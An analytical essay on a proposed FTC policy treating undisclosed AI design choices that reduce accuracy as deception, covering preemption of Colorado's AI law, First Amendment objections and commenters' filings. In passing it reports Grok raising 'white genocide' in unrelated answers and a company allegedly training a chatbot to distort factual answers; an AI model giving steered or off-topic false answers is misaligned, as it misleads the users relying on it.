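Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent. Using all the available data, the tool gets 850 of every 1,000 predictions right. The company then removes applicants' ZIP codes because they partly reveal race and it fears discrimination claims. The tool now gets 830 right, and the company doesn't tell the landlords about the change.

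The FTC would not object to the original 150 mistakes, because it accepts that errors caused by technical limits are not deceptive in themselves. But the 20 extra mistakes come from a design choice that the landlords did not know about and might not have wanted. If they would have bought a different tool had they known about that choice, the FTC could call the failure to disclose it deceptive.

The FTC allows for some ordinary design choices. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the agency acknowledges that AI systems balance goals such as brevity, clarity and accuracy, and that users sometimes ask for fiction. A footnote in the proposal also exempts limits that a company imposes for cybersecurity.

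The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. A sentence beside each score would probably be enough if it explained that the tool ignores ZIP codes to avoid discrimination and is slightly less accurate as a result. Arnold & Porter think it is unclear whether a company could say only that it designs its system to comply with anti-discrimination law.

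The FTC offers little evidence that developers are secretly distorting facts. Its main example is a company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. Sayyed, who used to run the agency's policy office, points out that the evidence for this is one news story about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies to find out whether any of them do this.

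### A presidential order aimed at Colorado

The FTC did not choose this subject itself. The White House had already tried to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill. An attempt to put a moratorium into a defence bill also failed, as Moriarty recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). (He is a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC.)

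In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain within 90 days when Section 5 displaces state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for draft legislation that would override them. It singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The FTC missed the 90-day deadline by almost four months.

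Colorado had replaced the law by the time the FTC published the proposal. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, according to *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), a joint filing by those two advocacy groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Developers must supply documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. If someone sues over discrimination that state law already forbids, SB 26-189 divides the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

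The FTC says the new law has much the same fault as the old one, because it could make an AI company liable for discrimination by its customers. Some developers might plausibly respond by altering their models, like the maker of the tenant-screening tool. But SB 26-189, the law the FTC criticises most, excludes AI systems that nobody intends for such decisions. It therefore gives developers no reason to make a general chatbot rewrite history, which is the FTC's most alarming example.

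### Can a company obey both laws?

The FTC relies on conflict preemption, which requires a real conflict between the state law and Section 5. (Congress can also override state law expressly, or regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. The FTC admits that the FTC Act contains no express override, and the states have long had consumer protection laws of their own.)

State and federal law can conflict in two ways. The first is when nobody can obey both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warnings, but federal rules did not let them change their labels on their own. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules prevailed.

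The tenant-screening company is not in that position.

| What the developer does | Colorado law | Section 5, as the FTC reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses ZIP codes** | Possible share of liability for discrimination | No hidden aim |
| **Removes them secretly** | Lower risk | Possible deception |
| **Removes them and tells landlords clearly** | Lower risk | No deception |

The third row shows that a company can obey both laws. As Sayyed points out, the FTC itself accepted the reason when it agreed that a clear disclosure prevents deception. The agency also wrote that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That is true, but the agency did not identify such a law. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state rules, says it knows of none.

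The second kind of conflict arises when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's pressure developers to alter their models in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes deception more likely. This is its best argument for preemption, but it is weak. Colorado requires documentation and notices, which should make hidden changes less likely. And if federal law preempted every state law that pressures companies to do something they might conceal, a great many state laws would be invalid.

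The FTC's one precedent, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), doesn't help it much. The Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that required natural gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. But Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over the interstate gas business, and it has not given the FTC comparable control over AI.

Ferguson seems to have had doubts as well. As Virginia's solicitor general, he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine", and Moriarty observes that the statement never quite declares Section 5 overrides any particular state law.

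EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes the more basic objection that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that Congress has refused to do so. The FTC could reply that it isn't making law, only warning companies that obeying a state law does not excuse deception. Sayyed, EFF and EFF's allies accept that narrower point. But EPIC is right that the warning may discourage companies from following state law, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

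### What did the companies promise?

ICLE doubts that the FTC has found a misleading claim to base a case on. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%". The terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gab AI and Grok all warn that outputs may be wrong. Grok's maker does advertise a "truth-seeking AI companion", but ICLE thinks a court might treat that as the kind of vague boast the FTC normally doesn't pursue.

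The FTC can reasonably reply that warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes does not disclose that the company designed it to give certain wrong answers.

The FTC's argument is weaker where it infers the promise. Under the agency's 1983 policy, if an implied claim is not evident from the advertisement, the FTC needs other evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understood the advertisement to make that claim. The proposal cites a finding that people accept AI answers without checking them over 90% of the time. Sayyed notes that this shows people rely on the answers but does not show what they think the developer trained the model to do. They may well expect a mixture of accuracy, safety and tact.

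An older FTC decision, *International Harvester* (1984), also causes difficulty for the proposal. The case concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. FTC staff argued that offering a tractor for sale implied that it was reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected this argument because it would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits", and treated the case as one of unfairness instead. In its AI proposal, the FTC relies on a rather similar implied promise but takes no position on unfairness. An unfairness case would require substantial injury, which is hard to show when someone merely dislikes the politics of an answer.

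The FTC's theory fits specialised tools better than chatbots. A landlord who buys a prediction can later compare it with what happened. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, there may be several sensible answers, and the FTC has no way to determine which is most accurate.

### Encyclopedias, newspapers and Fox News

The First Amendment objection is that the FTC would end up judging ideas. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) point out in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank's filing, that encyclopedias have made bolder promises than AI companies. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias "of any kind". The FTC sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods but never tested whether their articles were impartial.

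In 2004 the activist group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to act against Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman, declined because he could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Szóka and colleagues think the FTC likewise cannot police a claim that an AI is objective without deciding what is objective.

But they accept that the agency has some power here. It could act when a chatbot recommends a product because of a hidden payment. It might also act against a company that makes health claims that are easy to disprove. In *Rodale Press* (1967), for example, the FTC acted against a publisher that had advertised a book as having the answer to any health problem.

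Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that no neutral version of a chatbot exists for the FTC to compare with the steered one. After a model learns patterns from text, developers train it further to answer questions usefully, which requires people to choose which answers to reward. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies' choices about what to show are protected expression, and that the government may not "un-bias" them. The three groups argue that the same protection covers training choices, a question the Court has not settled.

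The FTC would answer that it is policing what companies claim about their models, not what the models produce. That answer is convincing when a company makes a specific promise. If a company advertises that it never trains its chatbot to favour a political party, but its training manual has instructions for staff to reward answers that favour one, the FTC can prove the claim false without deciding which party is right. The answer is much less convincing when the FTC infers a promise of neutrality just because a company sells a chatbot, since the agency must then decide which design choices count as bias. It concedes in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

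Disclosure raises a similar problem. The government can require a business to publish plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, such as the fact that a tool ignores ZIP codes. It has much less power to make a company say it puts "ideology" ahead of accuracy, when the company may believe it is correcting a bias in its data. The FTC could largely avoid this objection by promising to accept a factual description in the company's own words.

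The proposal's choice of examples would be harder to defend, since nearly all of them concern left-wing aims. A chatbot that refuses a request for safety reasons also departs from what its user asked for, but the FTC exempts some such refusals without explaining why consumers expect them. EFF and its allies also complain that the agency took no action against xAI after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. FTC investigations are often confidential, so the groups may not know of one, but Grok's odd behaviour was much better documented than the example in the proposal.

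### "Equity" in 2021 and 2026

EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a developer that follows Colorado's law does not mislead them. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The FTC could reply that the poll measures what people want, not what they believe about a particular product, and that a landlord in Ohio has no reason to know what Colorado requires.

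EPIC's examples of past enforcement are more telling. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without properly testing its accuracy, which especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino shoppers. The bias was a form of inaccuracy, so reducing false matches would have helped with both. The FTC can fairly say that its proposal doesn't discourage such corrections, because it applies to changes that make a tool less accurate, like removing ZIP codes.

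Still, the FTC's attitude has changed a great deal. In April 2021 it published advice to businesses titled "Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI". In 2026 it warned that companies might suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'". Congress did not change the ban on deception between the two statements. In 2021, a developer could reasonably have thought the FTC would approve of removing ZIP codes. A developer that removes them now may need a disclaimer.

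This flexibility is both a strength and a weakness of general law. Because Section 5 covers any deceptive practice, the FTC could act against DoNotPay without waiting for Congress to pass a law on AI legal services. But the FTC can also find an implied promise in almost any AI product and expect the developer to build the model to keep that promise or publish a warning. The developer may find it easier to change the model than to warn customers about its supposed bias. The ban on deception then works as a design rule that no legislature has voted for.

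The agency's leaders can also change the content of that rule, much as they reversed the case against Rytr. Moriarty expects future commissioners to build on the proposal. They might decide that a chatbot comes with an implied promise that it was trained only on lawfully obtained data, or that it recommends products without favouring advertisers. The second promise would help the agency act against a retailer's shopping agent that favours the retailer's own goods without disclosing it. EFF and its allies worry that a later commission could use the same theory against answers about climate science or vaccines.

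Courts could limit this discretion. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. But they can do so only if a company challenges the FTC in court. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter sent to the FTC in March, counted thirteen consumer protection cases about AI on the agency's website, and none seemed to have ended in a decision on the merits. The letter also quotes Ferguson's own 2024 complaint about agencies that announce "de facto rules" in supposedly non-binding statements.

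Some AI-specific statutes are vague, as people who prefer general law often object. Texas's HB 1709 defined "decision" too broadly, California's SB 53 leaves "single incident" undefined, and a judge struck down California's election deepfake law partly for vagueness. But "accuracy" and "ideological" in the FTC's proposal are no clearer. A statute at least has a fixed text, and someone who fears prosecution can often challenge it before it does much damage, as Christopher Kohls did in California. A policy statement is harder to challenge because it binds nobody until the FTC brings a case. Colorado's legislature also changed its mind about AI, but it had to pass a new law, whereas the FTC's proposal needed only two votes.

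Section 5 still has two advantages over AI-specific statutes. A first case under it costs a company far less than the penalties in Minnesota's nudification law could, and a bad reading of Section 5 is easier to abandon than a bad statute is to repeal.

A narrow AI-specific rule might achieve some of what the FTC wants while leaving regulators less discretion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest requiring commercial developers to disclose their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. System prompts already exist as text, so nobody would have to decide what counts as ideology, and the groups think such a rule might survive a First Amendment challenge. The rule would have exposed a prompt instructing a chatbot to favour one party, but the landlords would not have learned about the missing ZIP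 codes from it, because the developer made that change in the data.
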